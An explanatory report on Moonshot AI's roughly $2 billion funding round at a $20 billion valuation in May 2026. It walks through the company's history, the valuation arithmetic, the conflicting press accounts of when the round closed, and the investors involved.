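# Moonshot AI's $2 billion funding round at a $20 billion valuation, May 2026

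## What is Moonshot AI, and how does a funding round put a price on it?

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. On 7 May 2026 Huafeng Capital, a financial adviser to some of its investors, disclosed that Moonshot had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Long-Z, the venture arm of the food-delivery company Meituan, led the round. Song, in *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion*, ranked the deal among the largest private financings of any Chinese AI startup. About six months earlier, investors had valued the company at $4.3 billion.

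Moonshot is not listed on a stock exchange, and as of September 2025 it had published no financial results, according to a profile in The Wire China (2025). A year later it reportedly applied to list in Hong Kong, but TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) describes the application as confidential, so its accounts are not public. Most figures for its finances therefore come from investors, their advisers, or people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

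### The founders and the first Kimi

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, fellow alumni of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Wire China adds a fourth founder, Zhang Yutao, and *Behind the Term Sheet*, by the investment firm Cathay Capital, dates the founding to May. The Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "Dark Side of the Moon", after the Pink Floyd album, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Yang's favourite.

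Yang had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years and had worked at Google and Meta. His research is directly relevant to Moonshot's product. He was first author of Transformer-XL, a method for increasing the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, known as its context. ChinaTalk's introduction to a translated February 2024 interview with Yang lists the paper as one of his two most cited.

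Moonshot announced the Kimi chatbot in October 2023, and its main selling point was that it could handle long documents. The first version could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters, and five months later the company raised the limit to two million. Users could paste in a long contract or a stack of company reports and ask questions about all of it. Kimi became popular in 2024 for this ability and its AI search, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025).

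### The first $3.3 billion

A startup like Moonshot AI funds its growth by selling new shares in rounds. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the price and main terms and usually invests the most. Other investors then join on much the same terms. The valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the agreed share price.

Moonshot's first funding round implied a valuation of $300 million. In February 2024, when the company was less than a year old, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba led a $1 billion round that valued Moonshot at about $2.5 billion. Gulf News reported those numbers, citing people familiar with the deal, and Moonshot declined to comment. Meituan's investment arm was already a shareholder at the time.

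This is the only round for which a company that answers to stock-market regulators has confirmed some of the details. Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* puts its investment at about $0.8 billion for roughly 36 percent of Moonshot. Dividing the investment by the share gives about $2.2 billion for the whole company, a little under the press figure but close enough to support it. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* relays reports that nearly $200 million of the round came as vouchers for computing power rather than cash.

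Tencent, an internet company and major rival of Alibaba, invested that August. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Joins $300 Million Financing for China’s AI Unicorn* (2024) reported a round of a little over $300 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion, again citing unnamed people.

### DeepSeek and the advertising budget

Some of Kimi's popularity came from advertising. *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (Zhang, 2025) put Kimi's advertising spending for October 2024 alone at 199 million yuan, about $27 million, which made Kimi the sixteenth-largest advertiser among apps in China.

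In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1, which was cheap to run and free to download. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Moonshot launched its own reasoning model, k1.5, on the same day, but hardly anyone noticed. According to Pandaily, DeepSeek had 35 million daily users within a few weeks, without paying to attract them. Moonshot stopped advertising on several Android channels and stopped working with outside advertising platforms.

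The explanation inside the company was "external factors and internal strategic changes", while Zhang's sources said that Kimi was growing well enough on its own to do without advertising. Usage figures give the second explanation some support, although it sounds like an attempt to save face. Li (2025), writing for the research firm iResearch, counted the devices using each Chinese AI app per month. Kimi grew from 17.0 million devices in January to 20.7 million in March, while DeepSeek grew from 18.9 million to 105.5 million and Tencent's assistant Yuanbao from under one million to 42.9 million.

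So the common account, in which R1 drew Kimi's users away, is at best incomplete for those first months. Kimi was still gaining users while a much larger crowd went elsewhere. What it plainly lost was its standing: Reuters, citing the tracking site aicpb.com, had it third among Chinese AI apps by monthly users in August 2024 and seventh by June 2025. (A fall in rank need not mean a fall in users, and the counts themselves are rough. Yang claimed more than 36 million monthly users in early 2025, well above iResearch's tally of devices.)

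The episode also suggested that a better model could attract tens of millions of people without advertising, and that the advertising money might do more good in research. Moonshot's team reached roughly that conclusion, according to a source cited by Pandaily, and decided to concentrate on having the best underlying model.

### The turn to open weights

Moonshot kept its main models proprietary until July 2025, when it released Kimi K2 as an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. When they are open, anyone may download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) uses the term in this sense.

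Many news reports say "open source" instead, which implies more than Moonshot provides. A developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data private, and a licence can attach conditions. K2 came with a lightly modified version of a standard free licence, and Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* objected that the added marketing terms conflict with true open-source principles. The licence for K3, the model of July 2026, is stricter. Willison points out that a business that sells access to models must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. He also credits the company with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

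Moonshot followed DeepSeek's example in giving K2 away, and its engineers told The Wire China that K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. Cathay Capital says a company gains from giving away its main asset because openness earns trust, attracts talent and produces independent validation that no marketing budget could buy, though an investor has every reason to say so. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher, told The Wire China that once a leading company has taken a path, following it is safer than not. Openness also has a practical benefit for a company short of chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues, about K3, that an open model can turn other companies' computing power into an advantage for its maker.

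Moonshot still charges customers to use its models on its own servers. Most customers would rather not run a trillion-parameter model themselves, so they send requests through an API, an interface for software developers, and pay by the token, a unit of about four Latin letters or one Chinese character. In September 2025, The Wire China put Moonshot's price at $3.10 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's standard model.

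Investors came back at the end of that year, when IDG Capital led a $500 million Series C (startups letter their main rounds in order) and put in $150 million itself. Existing shareholders Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen also bought more shares. The round valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion. TechNode and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* both take these figures from the Chinese outlet LatePost, so the figures have a single source. Yang told staff in a letter that the company held more than $1.4 billion in cash, which would go toward computing capacity and K3. An insider said that with that much cash, Moonshot was in no rush to go public.

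### From a share price to a valuation

Nobody in a funding round buys the company. They buy new shares, and the valuation follows by multiplication. Suppose, with invented share numbers, that Moonshot had 900 million shares and sold 100 million new ones at $20 each. The sale brings in $2 billion. There are now a billion shares, and at $20 apiece they come to $20 billion. That is the post-money valuation, the worth of the company with the new cash in it. The pre-money valuation is the worth of the old shares alone at the same price, $18 billion. In general:

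- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised
- new investors' share = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

The new investors own $2 billion of a $20 billion company, or 10 percent. The existing shareholders are diluted, which means they hold as many shares as before but a smaller percentage of the company. A founder who owned 10 percent before the round would own 9 percent after it. That stake would still be worth $1.8 billion at the agreed price, since 10 percent of $18 billion equals 9 percent of $20 billion, but it would carry a smaller share of the votes and future profits.

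It matters which valuation a report means. If $20 billion were the pre-money figure, the company would be worth $22 billion after the deal and the new investors would own only about 9 percent. Press reports often leave this out, though the arithmetic sometimes settles it. In August 2024 Moonshot was seeking money at $3 billion pre-money, it raised a little over $300 million, and the reported valuation was $3.3 billion; TechNode (2025) duly calls that figure post-money. For February 2024 Alibaba's stake gives the answer. Had $2.5 billion been the pre-money value, the whole $1 billion would have bought 29 percent of the company, and Alibaba alone reported 36. Treating all the valuations as post-money gives this:

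| Round | Money raised | Post-money | Pre-money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 40% |
| August 2024 | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.0 billion | 9% |
| Series C, end of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion | $3.8 billion | 12% |
| May 2026 | $2.0 billion | $20 billion | $18 billion | 10% |

Between August 2024 and the Series C the headline valuation rose by $1 billion, but half of that was simply the new investors' cash. To see how far existing shares gained, one compares the post-money figure of one round with the pre-money figure of the next. From $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion is a rise of about 15 percent in well over a year, which is modest for an AI company in a boom and consistent with the trouble DeepSeek had caused. (Further rounds in early 2026 came between the table's last two rows, so the same comparison does not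 work there.)

Dilution also accumulates over successive rounds. A shareholder who held 36 percent in early 2024 and bought nothing afterwards would have had about 29 percent after the Series C. Alibaba bought in both later rounds, so its stake should have fallen by less.

Accounts of the 2026 deal also use the terms "closing" and "annualized recurring revenue" (ARR). A round closes when the parties complete the contracts and exchange money for shares, which can happen in stages and weeks after the first reports. The Alibaba-led round first closed at $800 million, with more investment to follow, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s New Valuation Is $3 billion, With Tencent Joining in*. ARR is a recent month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is an annual rate rather than actual sales for a year.

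### Why $20 billion is not a market value

The share price of a listed company is set by thousands of buyers and sellers who trade every day and can read its published accounts, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell. In a private round, a handful of buyers agree on a price once, after seeing documents that outsiders never see. Investors who find the price absurd stay out of the round, so the price doesn't reflect their opinion. In the May 2026 round, investors paid $2 billion for a tenth of Moonshot AI. The other $18 billion of the valuation is extrapolated from that sale, and the existing shareholders could not necessarily have sold their nine tenths at anything like that price.

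The buyers may also be paying for more than the shares. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and AI developers buy a lot of it. An investor who expects some of the money back as orders could sensibly pay a price that would be too high for a pension fund.

Alibaba described its holding in Moonshot as preferred stock, a class of share that typically carries rights that the ordinary shares of founders and staff lack. One common right is to get the original investment back first if the company is sold or wound up. Suppose the May 2026 investors had that right and Moonshot later sold for $5 billion. A tenth of the proceeds would be $500 million, but with the preference they would take back their full $2 billion, and the other shareholders would divide the rest. That protection makes a preferred share worth more than an ordinary one, so multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the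 company's value. The size of the overstatement depends on the contract. Still, the investors paid the agreed price, and there is seldom better evidence of a private company's value.

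## What was announced in May 2026, and when did the deal close?

When news of the round broke in early May 2026, the investors had agreed on a price but had probably not finished paying. Reports that the deal had closed came more than seven weeks later, at the end of June, and gave no exact closing date. In the meantime, much of the press wrote as though Moonshot AI already had the money.

### Two days in May

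LatePost, the Chinese outlet behind the published Series C figures, was also the first to report, on Wednesday 6 May, that Moonshot was about to complete a round of about $2 billion, which would lift its valuation past $20 billion. etnet's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面將完成20億美元融資* (2026) relayed the story that afternoon, and CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) gave a longer version in English. According to LatePost, Long-Z was leading the round and had put in more than $200 million, with China Mobile and the private-equity firm CPE joining.

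The reporting changed tense the next day, when Huafeng Capital released a statement. Just after noon on 7 May, Yicai Global (2026), citing Huafeng, wrote that Moonshot "has raised" the money. The adviser gave the same amount, valuation and lead investor as LatePost and added Tsing Ventures to the list of participants.

Huafeng advised some of the buyers, so it presumably knew the terms they had accepted, but it also had an interest in promoting the deal. It added that Moonshot still had considerable room to grow, according to vc.ru's *Китайская Moonshot, разработавшая чат-бота Kimi, привлекла около $2 млрд*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

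Nobody identified as speaking for Moonshot had confirmed the amount, the valuation or the list of investors. A Long-Z representative confirmed the fund's participation to Bloomberg for *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round*, but a Moonshot spokesperson did not respond. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Long-Z had led the round, but the article, which survives in a repost, poweredbyai.app's *China’s Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B valuation* (2026), omits the spokesperson's employer.

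Much of that day's coverage traces back to one adviser, Huafeng, so the number of headlines overstates the evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) cites TechCrunch, which cites a social media post by Huafeng. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* retells a Bloomberg report that cites Huafeng's statement. Verdict also misreports annualized revenue of $200 million as revenue of more than $200 million in April alone, about twelve times too much. LatePost's story appeared a day before Huafeng's statement, so it may have had its own sources, but the figures match so closely that both could come from the same people.

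Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported on 8 June that people familiar with the matter gave a valuation of $20 billion "after the investment", so the figure is post-money. In September, Reuters reporters saw a fund-raising document that put the amount raised in May at more than $2 billion, with Meituan, China Mobile and CPE among the investors, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. This document is probably the best evidence for the amount, because although companies write such documents to persuade, it is risky to misstate the size of a past round to investors who can check it.

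| Claim | Who made it in May | Later or separate support |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot raised about $2 billion | LatePost, Huafeng | Document described in The Straits Times |
| The valuation was $20 billion or more | LatePost, Huafeng | Unnamed people cited by Bloomberg Law |
| Long-Z led the round | LatePost, Huafeng | Unidentified spokesperson, to TechCrunch; Long-Z confirmed taking part, to Bloomberg |
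| Long-Z invested over $200 million | LatePost | – |
| China Mobile and CPE took part | LatePost, Huafeng | Document described in The Straits Times |
| Tsing Ventures took part | Huafeng | – |

### From "raised" to closed

According to the same Bloomberg report of 8 June, Moonshot was still "on the verge of closing" the round led by Meituan, though it had already begun early talks about the next one. Long (龙) repeated in *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值* that the round had not formally closed. A Moonshot spokesperson again had no comment.

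Other writers were already describing the deal as closed. Leci Zhang, in *Moonshot AI (月之暗面) Completes $2 Billion Funding Round*, a machine-assisted news item from the research firm EqualOcean, reported it closed on 7 May. Two days after Bloomberg's correction, the commentary account 节点AI (2026), in *半年估值暴涨近7倍，月之暗面再启20亿美元融资*, still described Moonshot as completing the round in May.

Reports that the deal had closed came on 30 June. The STAR Market Daily, a Shanghai financial paper, reported that the round at a $20 billion valuation had closed "in recent days" and that the next had begun, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面Kimi估值傳升至315億美元* (2026). The Shanghai Securities News reported the same from an unnamed source, according to Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*. The two papers' sentences on the closing are almost identical, which suggests a single briefing rather than two independent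 confirmations. People selling a new round also have an interest in presenting the last one as finished, and the STAR Market Daily's report drew partly on someone at an institution close to the company, who passed on revenue figures that Moonshot had shared in talks over the next round.

Even so, the dates are consistent. Sources described the round as open on 8 June and closed by 30 June, and "in recent days" suggests that it closed in the second half of the month. Nothing suggests that the deal ran into trouble, and some investors may have joined late. According to a 20 May headline in DoNews' *月之暗面*, a running list of the site's stories about the company, state capital was backing the financing. BlockBeats' *Kimi completes over $3.5 billion in financing, valuation rises to $35 billion* (2026) also lists several state-backed funds in the May round that Huafeng did not name. If investors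 were still joining after 7 May, then "raised about $2 billion" referred at least partly to money that had only been promised at that point.

Chen (陈, 2026), in *刚刚，月之暗面被曝又融 237 亿*, cites two entries from Qichacha, a commercial platform for looking up Chinese companies, that seem to give firmer dates. The first lists the Meituan-led round as completed on 7 May at a $20 billion post-money valuation. The second lists a "Series E" on 30 June, with no amount or valuation, and names investors including IDG Capital and state funds from Shanghai and Shenzhen.

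Neither Qichacha entry should be read as a government registry filing or used as a closing date. The 7 May entry seems to record the announcement, since Huafeng's statement came that day and Bloomberg's sources had the round still open a month later. The 30 June entry is harder to interpret. Chen treats it as a further round, but it may record investors who joined the same deal late, because the press reported the closing that day and the state funds fit BlockBeats' description of who joined the Meituan-led round. The series letters don't resolve this either. BlockBeats calls the May round Series D and the one that finished in July Series F, which leaves Series E unaccounted for.

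### How many rounds, and how much money?

LatePost called the May deal Moonshot's fourth round since January. The first three had brought in $500 million, $700 million and $700 million, so the new $2 billion raised the total to $3.9 billion in less than six months. Bloomberg's report of 8 June called the round after Meituan's the third financing in six months, but by LatePost's count it would have been the fifth.

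Much of the difference comes from what counts as a round. If a company lets in more investors a few weeks later at a higher price, that can be a new round or an extension of the old one. Bloomberg treated the early 2026 fundraising as an extension. In February, Bloomberg Law's *China AI Startup Moonshot Targets $10 Billion Valuation* (2026) described an expansion of a round that Alibaba and Tencent had already backed, and in March, when Moonshot sought up to $1 billion more, Bloomberg again wrote of an "expanded" round. If all the money raised in early 2026 belongs to one expanding round, Meituan's round is the second and the next is the third.

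(LatePost's list has no separate entry for that further $1 billion. Moonshot was seeking it at a valuation of about $18 billion, which is also the pre-money value of the May round. The simplest explanation is that the March request grew into the May round.)

The $500 million is harder to interpret, because Moonshot had also raised $500 million in its Series C, which became public on 31 December 2025. Either LatePost's "January" round is the Series C, dated later, or Moonshot raised the same amount twice within weeks.

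Some Chinese accounts list two rounds. Long puts $500 million in November, at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and another $500 million in January. 节点AI puts the Series C in December and a separate $500 million in January. A report from that January could support these accounts. CNBC's sources said Moonshot was close to finalizing a new round at a valuation of about $4.8 billion, according to Lin in *Moonshot AI lines up new funding at USD 4.8 billion valuation*. That figure matches the $4.3 billion valuation plus another $500 million.

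The case for a single round seems stronger. Bloomberg reported in February that talks on additional money had begun in late January, about a month after Moonshot secured $500 million at a $4.3 billion valuation, and mentioned no other $500 million raise in between. In mid-March, *Kimi's valuation has risen to 18 billion US dollars* (2026) reported three completed rounds in less than three months. The Series C and the two $700 million rounds account for all three, so a separate January round would be a fourth. The talks that CNBC heard about may have led to the first $700 million round, at a much higher valuation.

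LatePost's lifetime total allows a further check. It put everything Moonshot had ever raised at more than 37.6 billion yuan. Zhong (钟, 2026), in *月之暗面寻求 20 亿美元融资*, converts at about 6.79 yuan to the dollar in early June, which makes the total $5.5 billion; at a round seven yuan it would be $5.4 billion. BlockBeats gives the amounts of the older rounds, so one can add up the whole history:

- first round, mid-2023: $0.2 billion
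- February 2024: $1.0 billion
- August 2024: $0.3 billion
- Series C, end of 2025: $0.5 billion
- two rounds in early 2026: $1.4 billion
- May 2026: $2.0 billion

The sum is $5.4 billion. A separate January round would raise it to $5.9 billion, or about 40 billion yuan at Zhong's rate, well above what LatePost reported. Most of the amounts are of the "more than" kind, which could account for a missing $0.1 billion but hardly for $0.5 billion in the other direction. Small rounds missing from the list would push the sum up and leave even less room for a second $500 million. The document that Reuters saw had a total of more than $5.5 billion, which again fits the shorter list. (That total must leave out the $3.5 billion or so that Moonshot raised in July, and it may go back to the same company figures as LatePost's.)

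The January $500 million is most likely the Series C, though this is an inference from rounded numbers, and Moonshot has not published a list of its share sales that would confirm it. DoNews reported on 21 November that the company was close to a deal at about $4 billion, and on 31 December that the Series C was complete. If the last of the money arrived in January, the same round could be dated to November, December or January. In that case, the total for the half-year is still $3.9 billion, starting with the Series C. If the January money was a separate round, the total would be $4.4 billion.

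Accounts of these figures repeatedly confuse the amount Moonshot raised in half a year with its lifetime total. EqualOcean's Zhang gives the total as $3.9 billion, "over 37.6 billion CNY", in less than six months, which would require an exchange rate of more than nine yuan to the dollar. At Zhong's rate, $3.9 billion is about 26.5 billion yuan. Song correctly gives 37.6 billion yuan as the total since 2023.

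The other is to count money that a company is still seeking. 节点AI reports that Moonshot completed five rounds worth nearly $6 billion in the first half of 2026. Reaching that figure means adding $500 million from January, two rounds of $700 million, the $2 billion from May, and another $2 billion for a round that had entered early talks two days before. The sum is $5.9 billion, but Moonshot did not have the last $2 billion, about a third of the total.

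LatePost ranked Moonshot as the best-funded startup among China's large-model developers, based on the total it had raised since its founding. DeepSeek soon overtook it with a single round of about 51 billion yuan, which Chen reports was completed in June.

### The warning of 29 June

On 29 June, a day before the reports of the closing, Moonshot issued what it called a solemn statement about its fundraising, but it did not confirm the round. In the statement, printed by Caijing (财经网) in *月之暗面发布融资事宜严正声明* (2026), the company said that false offers of its shares were circulating and that it had found institutions and individuals it suspected of fraud.

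According to the statement, Moonshot handles all its fundraising itself and has appointed no outside financial adviser for sales of new or existing shares. This is consistent with Huafeng's account, since Huafeng claimed to have advised investors. But it confirms that Huafeng, the most widely quoted source on the May round, was not speaking for the company.

Holders of existing shares, including employees who received them as part of their pay, may sell only with Moonshot's approval. The company treats any other sale as void, will refuse to register the buyer, and reserves the right to pursue the seller for breach of contract. The rule also covers indirect sales. For instance, a middleman might set up a company whose only asset is a block of Moonshot shares (a special-purpose vehicle) and sell stakes in that company, which would leave Moonshot's list of shareholders unchanged. The ban explicitly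 covers such vehicles, arrangements in which one person holds shares on behalf of another, and contracts that pass on only the income from the shares. Someone who bought in one of these ways could end up with a claim against the middleman but none that Moonshot recognises.

People had an obvious reason to try, because the next round was reported on 30 June to value the company at $31.5 billion before any new money. Anyone who could still buy shares at the May price would seem to gain more than 50 percent at once, and a seller could charge a lot for the chance. The restriction also limited what the $20 billion valuation meant in practice for existing shareholders, since an employee with shares worth a fortune at that price could not sell them without permission.

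Moonshot confirms an investor's allocation of new shares only after the money arrives. It denied promising or reserving a place in a round for anyone, and it does not ask prospective investors for proof of assets. By its account, documents with a company seal that "guarantee" an allocation are therefore fake. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) adds in *月之暗面紧急声明* (2026) that Moonshot warned that unofficial offers of existing shares carry serious legal and financial risk, and published an email address for reporting them.

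## Who put in the money, and what did each stand to gain?

Long-Z put in more than $200 million, the only individual investment in the May 2026 round that has been made public. Press reports do not attribute the remaining sum, up to $1.8 billion, to particular buyers. Huafeng Capital named three other participants on 7 May, and from 19 May the press added several state-backed funds, all without amounts. The investors have said little about their reasons, and commentators have guessed at "strategic" benefits. However, the best-documented business between Moonshot AI and a shareholder involves Alibaba, which neither LatePost nor Huafeng named as a buyer in this round.

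### Long-Z, the lead investor

Long-Z invests for Meituan, a company listed in Hong Kong. With LatePost's figure for the payment, which etnet relayed, and the post-money valuation of $20 billion, Long-Z's part is easy to work out:

- share of the round: $0.2 billion ÷ $2 billion = 10 percent
- share of the company: $0.2 billion ÷ $20 billion = 1 percent

These figures are rounded, and the lead investor's "more than $200 million" is not an exact amount. Even $300 million would have been only 15 percent of the round and 1.5 percent of the company. Other buyers, whom most headlines didn't name, supplied nearly all the rest of the $2 billion.

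The leaders of two earlier rounds had contributed a good deal more:

| Round | Lead investor | Paid | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Alibaba | $0.8 billion | 80% | 36%, by Alibaba's own figure |
| Series C, end of 2025 | IDG Capital | $150 million | 30% | 3.5% |
| May 2026 | Long-Z | over $200 million | about 10% | about 1% |

(SCMP's *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion in funding round* names the venture firm HongShan as joint leader of the February 2024 round. Alibaba's payment left HongShan and everyone else about $0.2 billion to share.)

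Long-Z's small contribution means it had less at stake than the title of lead investor suggests. The price is not unreliable as a result, because the investors who paid the other $1.8 billion accepted it too. Meituan's investment arm already held Moonshot shares by February 2024, so Meituan's total holding should be larger than the 1 percent Long-Z bought in May, unless it has sold shares since. The older shares also complicate Long-Z's incentives, because a high price raises their value on paper but means the new money buys fewer shares. Which effect was larger for Meituan depends on the size of its earlier stake, which reports of the round do not give.

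TechNode listed Meituan's co-founder Wang Huiwen among the Series C buyers. His investment shows that someone close to Meituan knew Moonshot well before Long-Z led a round, but it is not evidence of what Meituan itself wanted.

Long-Z confirmed to Bloomberg that it had taken part in the round. One of its partners, Wang Xinyu, said that Kimi's annualized recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, after the release of the K2.5 model, and $200 million in April, according to TechNode (2026), which cites the Chinese paper National Business Daily. Having just bought at four times the Series C valuation, Long-Z had an obvious interest in publicizing this rapid growth, but the growth was also its stated reason for investing.

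Meituan's business suggests two other possible reasons for its investment. Meituan trains its own large language models, called LongCat, and has released open-weight versions since September 2025. The Moonshot stake could be insurance in case LongCat falls behind. Meituan also competes with Alibaba in food delivery, where both companies spent heavily on discounts in 2025, so the stake could be an attempt to stop Alibaba from having Moonshot to itself.

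The second reading doesn't fit the size of the stakes well. Alibaba probably still owned more than a fifth of Moonshot after the May round, and another 1 percent would give Meituan little power to oppose it unless the contract included special rights. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) notes that the precise terms of Long-Z's investment were undisclosed, so a board seat or a commercial clause is possible. The insurance theory is more plausible, but Meituan doesn't need shares to use Moonshot's models. Moonshot publishes their weights, so Meituan could download Kimi K2.6, the newest version in May, and run it on its own machines. Shares would matter more if Moonshot later restricted its licences, or if Meituan wanted help from Moonshot's engineers.

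The simplest explanation is that Long-Z, a venture fund, bought more of a company it already knew because it expected the shares to rise. The Next Web says Long-Z had been buying stakes across Chinese AI for 18 months, which fits a fund diversifying its investments at least as well as it fits a plan for food delivery.

### China Mobile

China Mobile is a telecoms operator controlled by China's central government, although some of its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The Standard described the buyer a little more exactly than LatePost and Huafeng did, as "an investment firm of China Mobile", but did not name the firm. So one of the group's funds probably holds the shares, and the operator may not have paid for them directly from its own budget.

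One candidate is the 链长基金 (roughly, "chain-leader fund"), which China Mobile set up in 2022. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) puts its size at 26 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion), with 58 investments, about three quarters of them in AI, quantum computing and robotics. Sina names some three dozen of the 58, and Moonshot is not among them, so the fund's connection to Moonshot is only a possibility.

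It would be an important one, though, because this fund works with companies after it invests. Sina reports that it invests to acquire abilities China Mobile's supply chain needs. The quantum computing startup 弧光量子 was already a supplier to China Mobile's cloud business, and after the fund invested, the two moved from a customer relationship to joint research. In April 2025, China Mobile also presented 21 of the fund's companies as a "joint fleet" for AI, each with an assigned role in computing power, models or applications. If the same fund owns part of Moonshot, some cooperation with China Mobile would be normal practice.

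In *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said cooperation "could eventually" build Kimi's agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, into China Mobile's telecom services. That would give Moonshot access to hundreds of millions of users and a steadier supply of computing power. The Next Web also mentioned access to distribution and infrastructure, but said the strategic implications of China Mobile's arrival "remain to be tested". Neither cited a contract between Moonshot and China Mobile.

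Some evidence supports each half of Wang's suggestion. On computing, China Daily reported that China Mobile plans to double its total investment in AI by the end of 2028. The plan includes exploring clusters of 100,000 AI chips and reaching 100 quintillion calculations a second on chips developed in China. Access to that computing power would be very valuable to Moonshot, which is short of it. But the plan runs to 2028 and relies on Chinese chips, whereas a key part of the computing behind the Kimi models comes from Nvidia chips at Alibaba. Moonshot would have to adapt its software to use both kinds well.

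As for customers, China Mobile has its own model to sell. The Star reports that the group has developed a large language model called Jiutian and more than 50 industry-specific models, and has carried out over 5,000 AI projects. It aims to bring Jiutian into the top tier globally, according to China Daily. Its sales staff would therefore be offering Kimi alongside an in-house model meant to compete at the same level. A partnership is still possible, since telecoms companies often sell other firms' products, and a better model could help China Mobile win orders that Jiutian would lose. But Moonshot is much less certain to reach the hundreds of millions of users than Wang's remark implies.

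### CPE and the firm called "Tsinghua Capital"

CPE is the most conventional investor on Huafeng's list. It is a private-equity firm, so it invests other people's money in companies and aims to sell the shares at a profit some years later. It began as part of CITIC, a state-owned conglomerate. Song gives its former name as CITIC Private Equity, and etnet still used an old Chinese name that translates as "CITIC industry fund". Yicai Global called it "Citic-backed", which suggests a continuing tie. These labels do not establish how much of CPE the CITIC group still owns or whether the group has a say in particular deals, so CPE's name alone is not enough reason to count it as another state investor.

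Reports of the round don't include how much CPE paid or any explanation from the firm, but what it stood to gain is fairly clear. Private-equity investors need a way to sell their shares, and by the time of the round Moonshot was preparing a stock market listing that could provide one. The Standard wrote that the company had reportedly considered listing in Hong Kong and had discussed it with two investment banks, China International Capital Corporation and Goldman Sachs. On 19 May, etnet's *「AI六小虎」月之暗面據報將拆除紅籌架構，為港上市鋪路* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had told its shareholders it would reorganize for such a listing. Someone who bought in May could hope to hold publicly traded shares within a year or so.

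The remaining investor on Huafeng's list appears under two English names. TechCrunch's article, which iAfrica reposted, calls the firm "Tsinghua Capital", while Yicai Global and Song write "Tsing Ventures". All of them worked from Huafeng's announcement, and their lists otherwise match, so the two names almost certainly refer to one investor. It is still unclear which investor that is, because neither name can be reliably matched to a Chinese one.

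The translation "Tsinghua Capital" makes the investor sound like a company belonging to Tsinghua University, while "Tsing Ventures" could be an independent firm that former students started and named after the university. Either would be a plausible shareholder, since Moonshot's founders studied at Tsinghua and Bloomberg describes Yang Zhilin as a former professor there. But a shared name and a network of alumni do not show that the university owns the firm, controls it or supplied its money. LatePost's shorter list, a day before Huafeng's, did not include the firm, which may mean that its contribution was one of the smaller ones.

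### The other $1.8 billion

On 19 May, twelve days after Huafeng's statement, the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe reported on Moonshot's latest list of shareholders, which included state-backed investors. Yicai Global (2026) summarized the report in English and named two new investors, China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Fund, which belongs to the city where Moonshot has its headquarters. The Chinese text, which PulseAugur's *Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot secures state-backed funding* reproduces, also names 国智投. Two days later, Cheng's unnamed sources confirmed that state-backed investors had joined. Cheng also listed the Beijing fund and China Mobile, but the third investor on that list was a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group, a state-owned investment company.

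Sina uses the name 国智投 for the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which China's industry and finance ministries launched in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8.8 billion). It is doubtful that the fund took part in the May round. The evidence that it invested in July is much stronger. Sina reports that it led that round, and Seoul Shinmun's *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (2026) also lists it among the main investors. The fund may have bought shares in both rounds, or Cailianshe may have listed it before it had invested. It is also possible that 国智投 on one list and the Guosheng fund on the other are the same investor under two names, since the other two entries match.

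Cailianshe reported that these investors were on the shareholder list and that the $2 billion round was nearing completion, but it didn't specify whether they had bought their shares in that round. Huafeng's statement makes clear that China Mobile did. The Beijing fund probably did too, though it could have bought in one of the two $700 million rounds earlier in the year. Cheng's article suggests the May round, because it contrasts the newcomers with shareholders from "prior to the latest round". The amount the fund paid is unknown.

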